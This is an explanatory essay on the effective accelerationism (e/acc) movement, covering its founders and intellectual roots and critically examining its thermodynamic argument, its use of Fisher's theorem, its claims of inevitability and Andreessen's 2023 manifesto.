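# Effective accelerationism: the belief that technological progress is good in itself, and the disputes over AI rights and industry incentives

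## What effective accelerationism is and where its ideas came from

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement whose followers want technology, especially artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible. A handful of pseudonymous Twitter users started it in 2022, and in 2023 prominent investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan added "e/acc" to their profiles. Followers expect technology and free markets to solve problems like poverty, war and climate change. Some also want intelligence to spread through space, in machines if human bodies cannot make the trip. They oppose most regulation of AI and call people who want to slow it down "decels", short for decelerationists. Opponents think it is reckless to rush a technology that could do irreversible damage.

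### The founders and the joke in the name

In May 2022 four accounts, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, published the newsletter containing the earliest known reference to e/acc. Beff Jezos announced the movement on Twitter the same month, in a post he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost" (a deliberately unserious one), according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The group had formed in late-night audio chats. In a later chat with Andreessen, transcribed on diyhpl.us as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, bayeslord recalled audiences of five to twenty people at three or four in the morning, and a month or two spent writing down beliefs that many technologists already held but had no name for. The founders published only their principles, without long rebuttals, and bayeslord later thought this had given critics less to attack.

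The founders' accounts of who did what do not quite match. Jezos credited the name to "Zesty", presumably @zestular. In July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which directs readers to an "original post by Swarthy". It is unclear whether Swarthy was one of the four. Speaking under his own name in 2023, Jezos mentioned only bayeslord as a co-founder. These differences matter little for the ideas, but they mean that no one person can settle what e/acc's principles are.

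The name mocks effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and part of which works on the risks of AI. Jezos said the group "decided to troll them a bit" because EA was popular. Its members had bonded over a dislike of EA and AI safety people, whom they saw as hall monitors trying to control everyone else. While an effective altruist might ask which charity saves the most lives per dollar, Jezos told listeners to find where their work would most speed up the "techno-capital machine", the accelerationists' name for markets and technology driving each other's growth. In a post that Mother Jones quoted, he called giving to charity "a waste", because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a company does, and recommended investing in startups.

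On 1 December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Reporters compared recordings of Verdon's talks with Jezos's voice on Twitter, and a media forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver confirmed the match. In an interview later that month, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon said the reporters had also gone through securities filings and his private Facebook account, and had contacted his investors. Forbes considered his identity a matter of public interest. Verdon, whose account had just passed 50,000 followers, replied that people he criticised now knew where to apply pressure.

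The identification also showed that the best-known advocate of faster AI stood to make money from it. Verdon had founded Extropic, which Fortune (2023) described as a stealth AI hardware startup, and in December 2023 the company announced $14.1 million in seed funding. His financial interest does not refute his arguments, but it affects how much anyone should rely on his judgement of the risks.

bayeslord described a less playful motive for the movement. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, about the possibility that some future invention will make civilisation very easy to destroy. bayeslord read it as a recommendation of world government, predictive policing and surveillance of everyone, and worried that people who thought this way were gaining money and political influence. The reading overstates Bostrom, who asked what it would take to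 stabilise such a world and did not claim that the actual world is like that. Still, the fear explains a good deal. Verdon told Fridman that he would support AI safety work if nobody else were doing it, and that his quarrel was with safety as "the perfect cover for centralization of power".

Fridman read out four aims from an early e/acc post: to harness more energy, increase human flourishing through population and economic growth, create artificial general intelligence, and develop transport to other planets and stars. Verdon called e/acc a "very thin cultural framework" that people were free to copy and alter, the way programmers fork code. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had already made one such variant, d/acc, which would speed up defensive and decentralising technologies first.

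### Land, the extropians and the complaint about stagnation

The word "accelerationism" and the view of capitalism behind e/acc both predate the movement and trace back to Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes his lifelong subject as the relationship between capitalism, artificial intelligence and the limits of human agency. He presented some of these ideas to academics, hackers and DJs in a 1994 talk called "Meltdown", according to RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026).

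Land's central claim is that capitalism is an autonomous force, even though people believe they use markets for their own purposes. A firm that declines a profitable new machine loses to one that buys it, the winner's profits pay for better machines, and the process continues whether or not anyone wants the result. Land's *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) describes this process in terms of feedback. A thermostat is a negative feedback circuit because it cuts the heating when the room gets too warm, which returns the temperature to where it was. Accelerationism is about positive feedback, where each change strengthens the next and the system moves further from its starting point, as when a microphone too near its loudspeaker begins to howl.

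In the 1990s Land expected the runaway process to end with artificial intelligence surpassing humanity and eliminating it. In 1994 he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future," a line quoted in d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. He thought nothing could stop the process, and according to Vincent Lê's *The No-Human Future* (2026), he welcomed the prospect of humanity's elimination as a blow to human narcissism.

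E/acc adopted much of Land's description of capitalism but reversed his evaluation. Andreessen, paraphrasing Land for the founders, said that companies are already crude AIs, built of people and machines, and that in Land's view they may have enslaved mankind. When another speaker said that e/acc instead sees capitalism as something that "keeps giving", Andreessen agreed, saying, "It's actually good." Lê accordingly distinguishes e/acc from Land by its expectation that machines will serve people. That distinction fits Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto argues from history, better than it fits Verdon. The 2022 notes, which argue from physics, credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence and describe Jezos as a post-humanist, meaning here someone who thinks that intelligence matters whether or not humans carry it.

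E/acc's optimism also has a precedent in the extropians, technology enthusiasts who gathered around a magazine and mailing lists from the late 1980s. Their name comes from "extropy", the opposite of entropy, or decay. The philosopher Max More listed "perpetual progress" first among their principles, meaning that people should keep removing limits on knowledge, lifespan and growth indefinitely. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, by a veteran of those lists, finds the same topics in e/acc, including nanotechnology, mind uploading and space settlement. This is evidence of a shared outlook but only weak evidence that the extropians directly influenced e/acc's founders, although the name Extropic does suggest that Verdon knew the word "extropy".

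Frustration with slow progress turned these older ideas into a movement in 2022. The economist Tyler Cowen had argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that American growth had begun to plateau. In 2019 Cowen and Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a new science of progress. The New Atlantis traces the progress studies movement to them. That movement works on removing obstacles to housing, clean energy and research. Andreessen told the founders of effective accelerationism that society's main problem since the 1970s has been too little change, and that when growth stops, politics becomes a fight over shares. Verdon, who came from theoretical physics, found it "heartbreaking" how little that field had progressed over the same period.

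Some people inside the industry then became cautious about AI. Verdon recalled that pessimism about technology was contagious in late 2021 and early 2022, and he thought it dangerous because people who expect a worse future help bring it about. One can accept Cowen's diagnosis without drawing Verdon's conclusion. Slow growth in housing or energy is a reason to remove obstacles there, but it doesn't show that AI, which was already moving fast, needed a push.

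### Other movements that use the word

Left accelerationists want to take over the technology and infrastructure that capitalism has built, especially automation, and use it to move beyond capitalism. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams set out this programme in 2013, in what e-flux (2025) describes as the first accelerationist manifesto. Verdon and Andreessen want to keep capitalism and think the market works.

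The violent far right uses "accelerationism" to mean a strategy of terrorism. Its militants attack people in the hope of provoking racial conflict and the collapse of society, so that they can then found a white ethnostate. Lê recounts that the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 devoted a section of his manifesto to "accelerationism". *Behind the Skull Mask* (2024), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, ranks militant accelerationism above al Qaeda and Islamic State as a terrorist threat in the West. GNET was still publishing on neo-Nazi groups that use the label in November 2026.

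These militants want to speed up a collapse, while followers of e/acc want to speed up growth, so their shared use of the word "accelerationism" isn't evidence that they share aims. The two are harder to separate intellectually. Land became a leading figure of the neo-reactionary movement, which rejects democracy, and has spoken well of e/acc. Followers of e/acc don't necessarily share his politics, and in an informal Twitter poll they split about evenly between left and right.

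### Terms and distinctions

Something is intrinsically good if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumentally good if it is valuable because of what it brings about. An evening with old friends is intrinsically good because it is worthwhile even if nothing comes of it. A visit to the dentist is instrumentally good because it prevents toothache. To see which kind of value someone attaches to progress, one can ask them to imagine technical progress that left every conscious being worse off. If they see nothing good in it, they value progress instrumentally.

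Followers of e/acc differ on whether technological progress is good in itself or good because it helps people. A contributor to *What is up with e/acc*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, wrote that most of them are apolitical and see a ban on AI much as other people would see a ban on penicillin. That is an instrumental argument, based on the lives AI could save. Another commenter objected that many, Jezos included, care more about AI as humanity's successor. Verdon's statement of the core thesis, that the process which produced us "is good and we should keep it going", could be read either way.

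People can also favour progress without claiming that it is always good. A manager who approves every holiday request unless she has a definite reason to refuse does not necessarily believe that every holiday is good for the firm. She has a presumption in favour of approval, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to refuse. Andreessen complained to the founders that this burden has shifted since the 1970s, and he blamed the precautionary principle, which he said treats anything new as harmful until someone shows otherwise. A presumption in favour of progress is easier to defend than a claim that progress is good in itself, because a decent track record is enough to support it. It is also weaker, since specific evidence of harm can defeat it, and it works best where mistakes are reversible.

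Moral status means being owed moral consideration for one's own sake, while legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights or duties in law. Most people think a dog has moral status, so someone who kicks a dog wrongs it, but dogs generally lack legal personhood and cannot own a house or sign a lease. A company can own a house and sue a tenant, though nobody thinks it has feelings. Lawmakers could therefore give an AI system legal personhood for convenience, as they did with companies, without believing that it feels anything. They could also deny legal personhood to a system that does feel, just as the law denied rights to enslaved people, whose moral status should never have been in doubt.

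Three more terms come from the debate about AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as opposed to one that only plays chess or translates. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. The movement's founders have repeatedly said they support alignment work, which bayeslord prefers to call reliability engineering. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed millions but left survivors able to rebuild would be a lesser catastrophe. Existential risk is the hardest case for the presumption in favour of progress, because that presumption relies on people noticing and correcting mistakes.

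### Three questions about e/acc

If technological progress is good in itself, and not only when it makes lives go better, then a future in which machines flourish but humans do not might still count as a success. Some accelerationists accept this implication.

Verdon asked Fridman why free speech should belong "to biological intelligences only". Critics reply that many people still lack protections that others take for granted, which raises the question of whether machines could get rights before those people do.

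Verdon trusts competition to give AI developers and investors an incentive to build reliable systems, since customers want them. Competition does much less to prevent externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside the transaction, such as an existential risk that would fall on everyone.

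## 2022: the argument that the laws of physics favour progress

The founders' most ambitious argument for progress starts from thermodynamics. Verdon and bayeslord set it out in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which opens with the origin of life and finishes with advice about markets and AI. They wrote it as loose bullet points, so readers have to put the argument in order for themselves. It comes to about seven steps:

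1. Life began through "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's name for a process in which matter rearranges itself so that it takes in energy from its surroundings and gives it off again as heat. The process is physics. Whether it explains the origin of life is a hypothesis.
2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. Verdon and bayeslord present this as physics too, but it goes well beyond what England showed.
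3. Many copies of a thing that captures energy capture more than one copy does, which is why life replicates. Evolution is a special case of step 2. This is an interpretation of biology, and it stands or falls with step 2.
4. Intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale, because it lets an organism spot patterns that help it get resources. From here on the argument works by analogy.
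5. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to the most useful ones, so it is itself a form of intelligence. This is an analogy as well.
6. Variety speeds up adaptation, according to a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, and regulators reduce variety. The theorem is real mathematics, but its use against regulation is another analogy.
7. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the growth of larger, smarter civilisations, whether or not the minds in them are biological. This is a value judgement.

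Someone could accept the first six steps and still reject the seventh. But the physics is worth checking first, because it makes the argument look different from ordinary enthusiasm for technology.

### Entropy and free energy

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements would look the same from outside. A hundred coins tossed onto a tray can land all heads in only one way, but they can land as fifty heads and fifty tails in about 10²⁹ ways. Repeated shaking will therefore bring the coins close to an even split and will never, in practice, return them to all heads. The second law of thermodynamics applies the same reasoning to atoms: the total entropy of an isolated system practically never falls. Quanta Magazine (2024) gives the example of a vase, which can be broken in an instant even though it takes months to make.

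Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. At a fixed temperature T it is F = E − TS, where E is the energy and S the entropy. The air in a room holds plenty of heat, but it can't run an engine because it is all at one temperature. Sunlight is much more useful because it comes from a surface at about 6,000 kelvin, far hotter than Earth. Earth sends about as much energy into space as it receives, but as infrared at about 288 kelvin, with roughly twenty photons leaving for each one that arrives. Plants and the animals that eat them live off the difference between the incoming and outgoing light.

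A living thing can therefore build up order inside itself as long as it produces more entropy outside. Verdon is right that every organism and every civilisation needs free energy. The dispute is over whether the laws of physics favour those that use more of it.

### What Crooks, Jarzynski and England showed

Verdon and bayeslord derive step 2 from what they call the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". The name runs together two relations, which Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks found in the late 1990s, with an older theorem about small disturbances. The two relations are easiest to see in an experiment. Suppose someone pulls a folded molecule open in water, many times over, and measures the work W that each pull takes. The water jostles the molecule, so W varies. The experimenter then runs the procedure backwards and lets the molecule fold up again. Crooks's relation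 is

P(W) / R(−W) = e^((W − ΔF)/kT)

Here P(W) is the probability that opening the molecule takes work W, and R(−W) is the probability that the backward run returns exactly that much. ΔF is the difference in free energy between the open and the folded molecule, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Averaging over all values of W gives Jarzynski's relation:

average of e^(−W/kT) = e^(−ΔF/kT)

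W − ΔF is the work the pull wastes, or dissipates. If a pull wastes 10 kT, the ratio in Crooks's relation is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The odds of seeing a process run in reverse fall exponentially as the work it dissipates increases.

That is presumably where the word "exponentially" in step 2 comes from, but Crooks's relation compares a process with its own reversal, not one future with another. A house fire gives off a great deal of heat and will never run in reverse, but that doesn't mean houses tend to catch fire.

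England used the same idea to work out how much heat something must give off when it copies itself. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, the preprint of an article he published in 2013, starts with one bacterium in a warm broth. After one division there are two. The reverse, in which one of the two turns back into the food it came from, is fantastically unlikely but not strictly impossible, and the ratio between the two probabilities sets a minimum on the entropy that copying produces. In the 2013 version the result is

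Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

where Δs is the total entropy that one act of copying produces (in units of k), g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ is the rate at which each one reverts to its ingredients. Part of Δs is the change s inside the system of replicators and ingredients, and the rest comes from the heat q that goes into the surroundings. So the minimum heat is

q ≥ kT × [ln(g/δ) − s]

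A replicator that grows faster or lasts longer has to give off more heat. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that the minimum entropy change, Δs, is zero when there is no net growth, meaning that the replication rate g equals the decay rate δ.

An inequality like this sets the minimum heat a replicator must produce to grow at a given rate. It doesn't imply that whatever produces the most heat will win. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) says only that a replicator that dissipates more has "the potential to grow faster". Such a replicator may also just waste the energy. Similarly, a car needs some minimum amount of fuel to reach 100 kilometres an hour, but burning extra fuel with the brakes on doesn't get it to that speed sooner.

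One of England's own examples even counts against this argument, because the molecule that has to release less heat comes out ahead. He considered a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles every hour and has a half-life of about four years. Copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA has a half-life of around 30 million years, so copying it at the same speed would take at least 16 kilocalories per mole, which is more than the reaction can supply. England noted that this fits with other arguments that life began with RNA.

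People may have misinterpreted the bound itself. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, extended it to populations of any size n and found a minimum of ln(g/δ) + ln n. This would grow without limit as the population grew, but no real replicator produces infinite entropy each time it copies itself. So a population cannot both grow and revert to its ingredients at fixed rates per member. Real organisms die by turning into something else, such as waste, so their growth and death are separate processes, and no general law connects them.

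For the bacterium *E. coli*, the minimum heat depends heavily on how the chance of reversal is estimated. England based his estimate on the time it would take for all the cell's protein bonds to break apart in water, and found that the cell gives off less than three times the minimum. Nobody has ever seen a bacterium die that way, so Kolchinsky used the observed death rate instead, about one in 2,000 per generation. He got a minimum of 7.6, while the cell actually produces roughly 330 billion in the same units. Because this minimum is more than 40 billion times below the real figure, it is of little use for understanding bacteria and even less for understanding economies.

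### The later theory, and the whole universe

Defenders of the notes have stronger support in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, a later paper from England's group that Verdon and bayeslord cite, because it compares one possible outcome with another. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay by a LessWrong contributor who checked the derivation and found it basically sound, explains that the comparison has four parts. An outcome is more likely if it is closer to thermal equilibrium, if the steps leading to it are easy to reverse, if the routes to it dissipate more work on average, and if that amount varies little between routes. The third part favours dissipation, so step 2 has some basis. But dissipation makes an outcome more likely only when the other three parts are equal, and those contain nearly all the chemistry and biology.

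The essay tests the theory on a tree. Sunlight falls on its leaves, and all of that energy eventually becomes heat. If the tree dies, the sunlight falls on bare soil and becomes heat at about the same rate, so dissipation gives no reason to expect a tree there. The same problem arises with planets. Mercury is smaller than Earth but closer to the sun, so it absorbs and gives off roughly as much solar energy, yet it has no life. To predict where life will appear, a scientist still has to study the conditions in each place, and the formula saves little of that work.

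The theory also assumes that something outside the system does work on it, as sunlight does on Earth. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does work on it, so the theory may apply to ponds and planets but not to the universe as a whole, which "the will of the universe" refers to. Life would also be a poor way to produce entropy, if that were the aim. Apart from the entropy of the cosmic horizon, most of the entropy in the observable universe belongs to black holes, and *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* calculates that throwing a batch of nutrients into one produces more entropy than feeding them to bacteria could. This objection is strong against the 2022 wording about converting free energy "to more entropy", but weaker against Verdon's later statements, which emphasise the energy that a civilisation captures for its own upkeep and growth.

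England doesn't seem to have commented publicly on e/acc. He did object to how Dan Brown's novel *Origin* (2017) used his research, which a character cites to argue that life needed no God. England replied in the Wall Street Journal under the headline "Dan Brown Can't Cite Me to Disprove God". The philosophy blog Psybertron called the headline clickbait and attributed it to the newspaper, but England himself complained about his "literary doppelgänger". A remark in his 2012 preprint bears more directly on e/acc. England wrote that physicists who follow the atoms cannot attribute any more agency to those in a bacterium than to those in the sugar it eats. On that view, the universe has no will to follow, though Verdon and bayeslord put its "will" in quotation marks.

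Some sympathisers don't seem to rely on the physics. One, writing in Turing Church in 2023, agreed that people should align with the will of the universe, but suspected that explaining how life and consciousness arise will take new and perhaps very different physics. Someone who can doubt the argument from physics and still accept its conclusion probably reached that conclusion another way.

The analogies in steps 4 and 5 have a simpler problem. A company resembles an organism in some ways, since it takes in resources, competes and can die, but customers don't reward it for using energy. An aluminium smelter uses far more electricity than a children's hospital, but hardly anyone would say it matters more. Profit, energy use and benefit to people are different quantities, and a market that selects for profit doesn't automatically increase the other two.

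### Fisher's theorem and the case against regulation

Verdon and bayeslord use Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, to argue that society should keep as much variety as possible. In the theorem's simplest form, selection raises a population's average fitness in one generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. Fitness means the average number of offspring.

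In a population where half the members have fitness 1.0 and half have 1.2, the mean fitness is 1.1. Each type is 0.1 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. In the next generation the fitter type makes up 0.6/1.1 of the population, or about 54.5 per cent, and the mean rises to about 1.109. The increase is the variance divided by the original mean, 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009, which matches the theorem. If every member had fitness 1.1, selection would have no differences to act on and the mean would not change.

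The calculation does not depend on whether the fitter type is good for anyone. It would give the same result if the two types were bacteria on a hospital ward and the fitter one was resistant to antibiotics. If it is applied to firms, with growth in place of offspring, a firm that grows because it makes a better pump counts as much as one that grows because it dumps its waste in a river.

The example also shows why regulation need not reduce variety. If a government fines the firm that dumps its waste, the two firms still do different things and selection continues, but the clean firm now grows faster. Some rules do reduce variety, such as a regulator approving only one reactor design, and Verdon and bayeslord have a point about those. But in their notes they treat all regulation as if it made firms alike, when some rules only change which firms succeed.

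Their other reasons for distrusting central control are better, and don't depend on Fisher or thermodynamics. Officials work with crude models of a complicated society. They see only part of it, and information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy. Corruption at the top can spoil everything below. Economists had argued along these lines for decades, and it's a serious argument against planning an economy in detail. In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Verdon said that he used to want pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is right. Because so little information reaches the top, he would have the top make only a few broad decisions, as a central bank does.

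Hsu, who is friendly to e/acc, objected to maximising variety without limit. People who worry about AI, he suggested, would say they want as much variety as possible while keeping the risk of a disaster for humanity very low. Verdon replied that nobody can have both, because the surprising successes also come from the tails of the distribution. He compared society to investors, who can protect their savings by staying out of the market but then never get richer.

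The reply is weak because people can often tell the good tail of a distribution from the bad one well enough to restrict only the bad one. A government can ban private stocks of smallpox without giving up anything that patients or scientists would miss. Fisher's theorem is also about populations with many members. When one type of bacterium dies out, the others go on, and average fitness rises. A mistake that killed everyone would leave no survivors to raise the average. Verdon's investors get richer on average because they take calculated risks and don't bet everything they own on a single one.

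### From what the universe does to what people should do

Even if all the physics were right, and the universe did favour civilisations that capture more energy, step 7 would still need another premise. David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moral writers describe how things are, and then suddenly begin to say how things ought to be, without explaining how they got from one to the other. "The universe tends towards larger civilisations" describes how things are. To reach "people should build larger civilisations", someone has to add that people ought to promote whatever the universe tends towards, which no measurement could show.

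The added premise is also hard to believe once stated. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her body to return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. The doctor might be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that would not justify refusing treatment. For most of history, a large share of children also died of natural causes before they grew up, and nobody thinks this was a reason to let it continue.

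T. H. Huxley, the biologist who had done most to defend Darwin in public, gave this objection its classic form in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He was answering people who wanted society to imitate natural selection. He said that "fittest" only means best suited to the conditions, so if the northern hemisphere cooled, the fittest plants might be lichens. Huxley thought that ethical progress meant combating what he called the cosmic process, because a decent society keeps alive many people whom that process would have eliminated.

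A follower of e/acc could answer that Huxley's decent society is also part of the cosmos, so its members cannot be combating the cosmic process. That may be true, but the same reasoning applies to regulators and AI safety researchers. If everything that happens expresses the will of the universe, then a law that slows down AI expresses it as fully as a new data centre does, and appealing to that will gives no reason to support one over the other.

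G. E. Moore added a test in *Principia Ethica* (1903), where one of his targets was Herbert Spencer, a philosopher who had tied ethics to evolution. If "good" meant "more evolved", it would make no sense to ask whether something more evolved was good. The question plainly does make sense, so the two terms cannot mean the same thing. The test fits Verdon's recent statements better than the notes of 2022, which only talk about following a tendency. In December 2024, Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* quoted his Jezos account as saying that e/acc was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us", which readers could take as a joke. He was more definite in the Manifold interview. He said that e/acc is a framework for describing what is good from first principles in physics, and that its measure is the free energy a civilisation captures and uses. He referred to the Kardashev scale,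 which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. He also said that suffering was, from a physical standpoint, "not even an objective thing".

Moore's question applies here. If two civilisations each captured half the energy of their star, the measure would give them the same score, even if one had free citizens and the other tortured slaves. Anyone who thinks the first is better already believes that energy isn't all that is good.

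"Good" and "captures free energy" could still be two names for one thing, despite Moore's test. "Is water H₂O?" was once an open question too, and the answer turned out to be yes. But chemists had evidence for their answer, while Verdon relies on an argument about pleasure and pain. He says these evolved as signals of how likely a creature is to survive and pass on its genes or ideas. Since they are a "biased and noisy estimator" of persistence, he argues, it would be better to drop the signal and aim at persistence directly.

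This is his most interesting argument for the measure, but hospices are a good reason to reject it. They show that why pain is bad is a separate question from what it evolved to do. A nurse who gives morphine to a dying patient doesn't help the patient survive. If pain mattered only as a signal of danger, relieving it would be pointless once nobody could do anything about the danger, yet almost everyone thinks that this is when relief matters most.

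Capturing more energy also does not guarantee lasting longer. Cyanobacteria have lasted for more than two billion years on very little energy each, while a civilisation could harness a whole star and destroy itself a century later. Verdon links energy capture to persistence through the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things persist by predicting their surroundings and avoiding surprises. He told Hsu that he was working with people from Friston's lab on papers about this. They will have to distinguish two meanings of "free energy". In Friston's theory, it is a statistical measure of how badly an organism predicts what it senses, and organisms keep it low. The free energy that Verdon wants civilisation to maximise is the kind in sunlight and fuel.

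A modest version of the argument avoids Hume's objection by starting from an explicit value judgement, that civilisation should last as long as possible, and using physics only to work out the means. Many people who worry about AI would accept that starting point. But it doesn't lead straight to acceleration, because someone who cares above all about how long civilisation lasts has a very strong reason to avoid technologies that might end it. Verdon's answer is that standing still is the greater danger. He described an asteroid wiping out a stagnant Earth that had failed to prepare for it. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs arrive roughly once in a hundred million years, so spending an extra century on safety would add a risk of about one in a million. Thermodynamics doesn't help to establish whether developing AI faster would carry a smaller risk.

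### If progress is inevitable, why campaign for it?

When critics say that people have no obligation to follow the universe's tendencies, accelerationists can reply that people can't avoid doing so. In the Manifold interview, Verdon tied progress to a generalised second law and called it "inevitable". He expects every path to happen, from gene-edited humans to machines with no connection to people, and he told Hsu that he was at peace with this: "You don't actually have the power to stop progress". Mother Jones had already reported that fans of e/acc consider faster innovation both morally good and inevitable.

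The claim that physics favours technological progress is hard to reconcile with the call for people to support it. If people can choose to slow technology down, the physical tendency towards progress can't be very strong, and if they can't, there is no need for a movement urging them not to. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* makes a similar point about gravity: a person thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey it.

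Accelerationists had complained about this before e/acc existed. Xenogothic's *How Green Was My Velocity* (2019) collected reactions to an earlier attempt to turn acceleration into a cause people could join. Land, posting as @Outsideness, commented that accelerationism "was meant to raze all of this moral exhortation". Another commenter argued that if a conscious agent can embrace the process, it isn't acceleration but an ideology that has branched off from it. For these writers accelerationism described something that happens to people, whereas e/acc turned it into advice, which makes sense only if people could do otherwise.

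Verdon often talks as though they could. In the same interview he said that "the world is way more steerable than you think", and that without a counterweight to the pessimists there would have been "pretty bad outcomes". He said his side had won the fight over regulation, at least for now. He still believes that pessimists help to bring about the future they fear, an effect he now calls hyperstition. If he is right, beliefs change what happens, and at least some futures are not inevitable.

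He could reconcile these statements by saying that only the long-run direction is fixed. Things get better "on a sufficient timescale", he told Hsu, with fluctuations, and people can still decide how much needless suffering there is along the way. A result can also be inevitable because people will work for it, as a village's harvest may be certain only because its farmers are certain to sow. On this reading, e/acc is part of how inevitable progress comes about, so campaigning for that progress is not contradictory.

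With this reconciliation, however, he can no longer use his reply to Hume. If people can affect the speed and route of progress, they need reasons to prefer one speed or route to another, and "it will happen anyway" doesn't give them one. People who want AI to arrive twenty years later, with better safeguards, are also choosing a route.

The strongest part of the inevitability argument is about competition rather than thermodynamics. Hsu asked Verdon to imagine a world in two halves, one that slows AI down and one that doesn't. The fast half would come to dominate and the slow half would stop mattering, which is roughly what Verdon means by his slogan "accelerate or die". The argument has some force, because a country that held back alone could well lose out. But the outcome depends on whether others hold back too. Hsu inferred that only a world government could make them, and Verdon thought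 that even then some rebellious group would carry on in a basement. Frontier AI currently needs enormous data centres, which are much harder to hide than a basement project, and states have sometimes limited dangerous technologies by treaty without forming a world government.

In Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025), Mike Brock, a former technology executive, attacked the idea that technological progress is inevitable. He argued that e/acc is a form of technological determinism, the belief that innovation follows a set path which people can accept but not direct. He compared it with Marxism, whose followers declared revolution inevitable and so sidelined debate about the means, and with the belief that deregulation was inevitable. In each case, he wrote, the belief served a political purpose, because if the outcome is certain, critics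 are just obstacles and nobody has to answer them. Brock wanted societies to keep making choices about technology through democratic control.

His criticism is fair when applied to Verdon's statements that nobody can stop progress, and to the habit of calling opponents "decels" instead of replying to them. His charge that the movement is fascist is less fair, because being wrong about inevitability doesn't imply wanting a dictatorship. His evidence for the charge comes mostly from Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, while Verdon has argued most consistently that no government or company should hold too much power over AI.

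Determinism also fits poorly with history. Bashir, a critic quoted by Studio Dirt, called e/acc's sense of inevitability "ahistorical", and many examples support this. Supersonic passenger flights began in the 1970s and ended in 2003. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and industry replaced them. And if caution has held progress back since the 1970s, as Andreessen complains, then people can slow it down.

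## 2023: the argument from the historical record of progress

Many people who sympathise with e/acc simply believe that technology has made life much better over the past three centuries, so more technology will make it better still. They have no interest in thermodynamics. Andreessen put this view to the movement's founders in the early 2023 Twitter chat that diyhpl.us transcribed. He said society was missing out on gains in human welfare, so "we need to slam the throttle forward as hard as possible". He asked whether that was e/acc, and Verdon replied, "Nailed it." Another speaker added that most people in history had lived about as badly as the survivors of a nuclear winter would, and that technology had rescued people from such lives.

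That October, Andreessen (2023) presented the case as a creed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where dozens of sentences begin "We believe". He argues that an economy can grow through more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, only technology can keep growth going forever. Markets direct it well, in his view, because entrepreneurs can learn from prices what people want. Verdon and bayeslord, under their Twitter names, come first in the manifesto's list of "patron saints".

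### What kind of good Andreessen takes progress to be

Andreessen mostly values progress for what it does for people, though some passages do something else.

| What Andreessen said or wrote | How he treats progress there | Reason for reading it that way |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation since the 1970s has cost people gains in welfare (chat) | Instrumental good | Welfare is the aim |
| People who fight progress now get the moral credit (chat) | Default | He is complaining about who has to justify themselves |
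| "everything good is downstream of growth" (manifesto) | Instrumental good | Growth matters as the source of good things |
| Advancing technology is among "the most virtuous things that we can do" (manifesto) | Close to an intrinsic good | He praises the activity without naming a result |
| The Precautionary Principle is "deeply immoral" (manifesto) | Default | He wants new things allowed until someone shows harm |
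| Slowing AI will cost lives (manifesto) | Instrumental good | The lives are what matters |

The line about virtue could mean that advancing technology is good in itself, or that it is good for its effects, as nursing is virtuous mainly because it helps patients. Andreessen does treat something as good in itself when he writes about the romance of trains and skyscrapers and the satisfaction of building something new. But he is praising the experience of building, which a person can love without believing that everything built improves the world.

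Andreessen would presumably see nothing good in technical progress that left every conscious being worse off, since in his manifesto he promises riches for everyone and insists that the techno-capital machine "works for us". Verdon's measure, the energy a civilisation captures, doesn't depend on whether anyone benefits.

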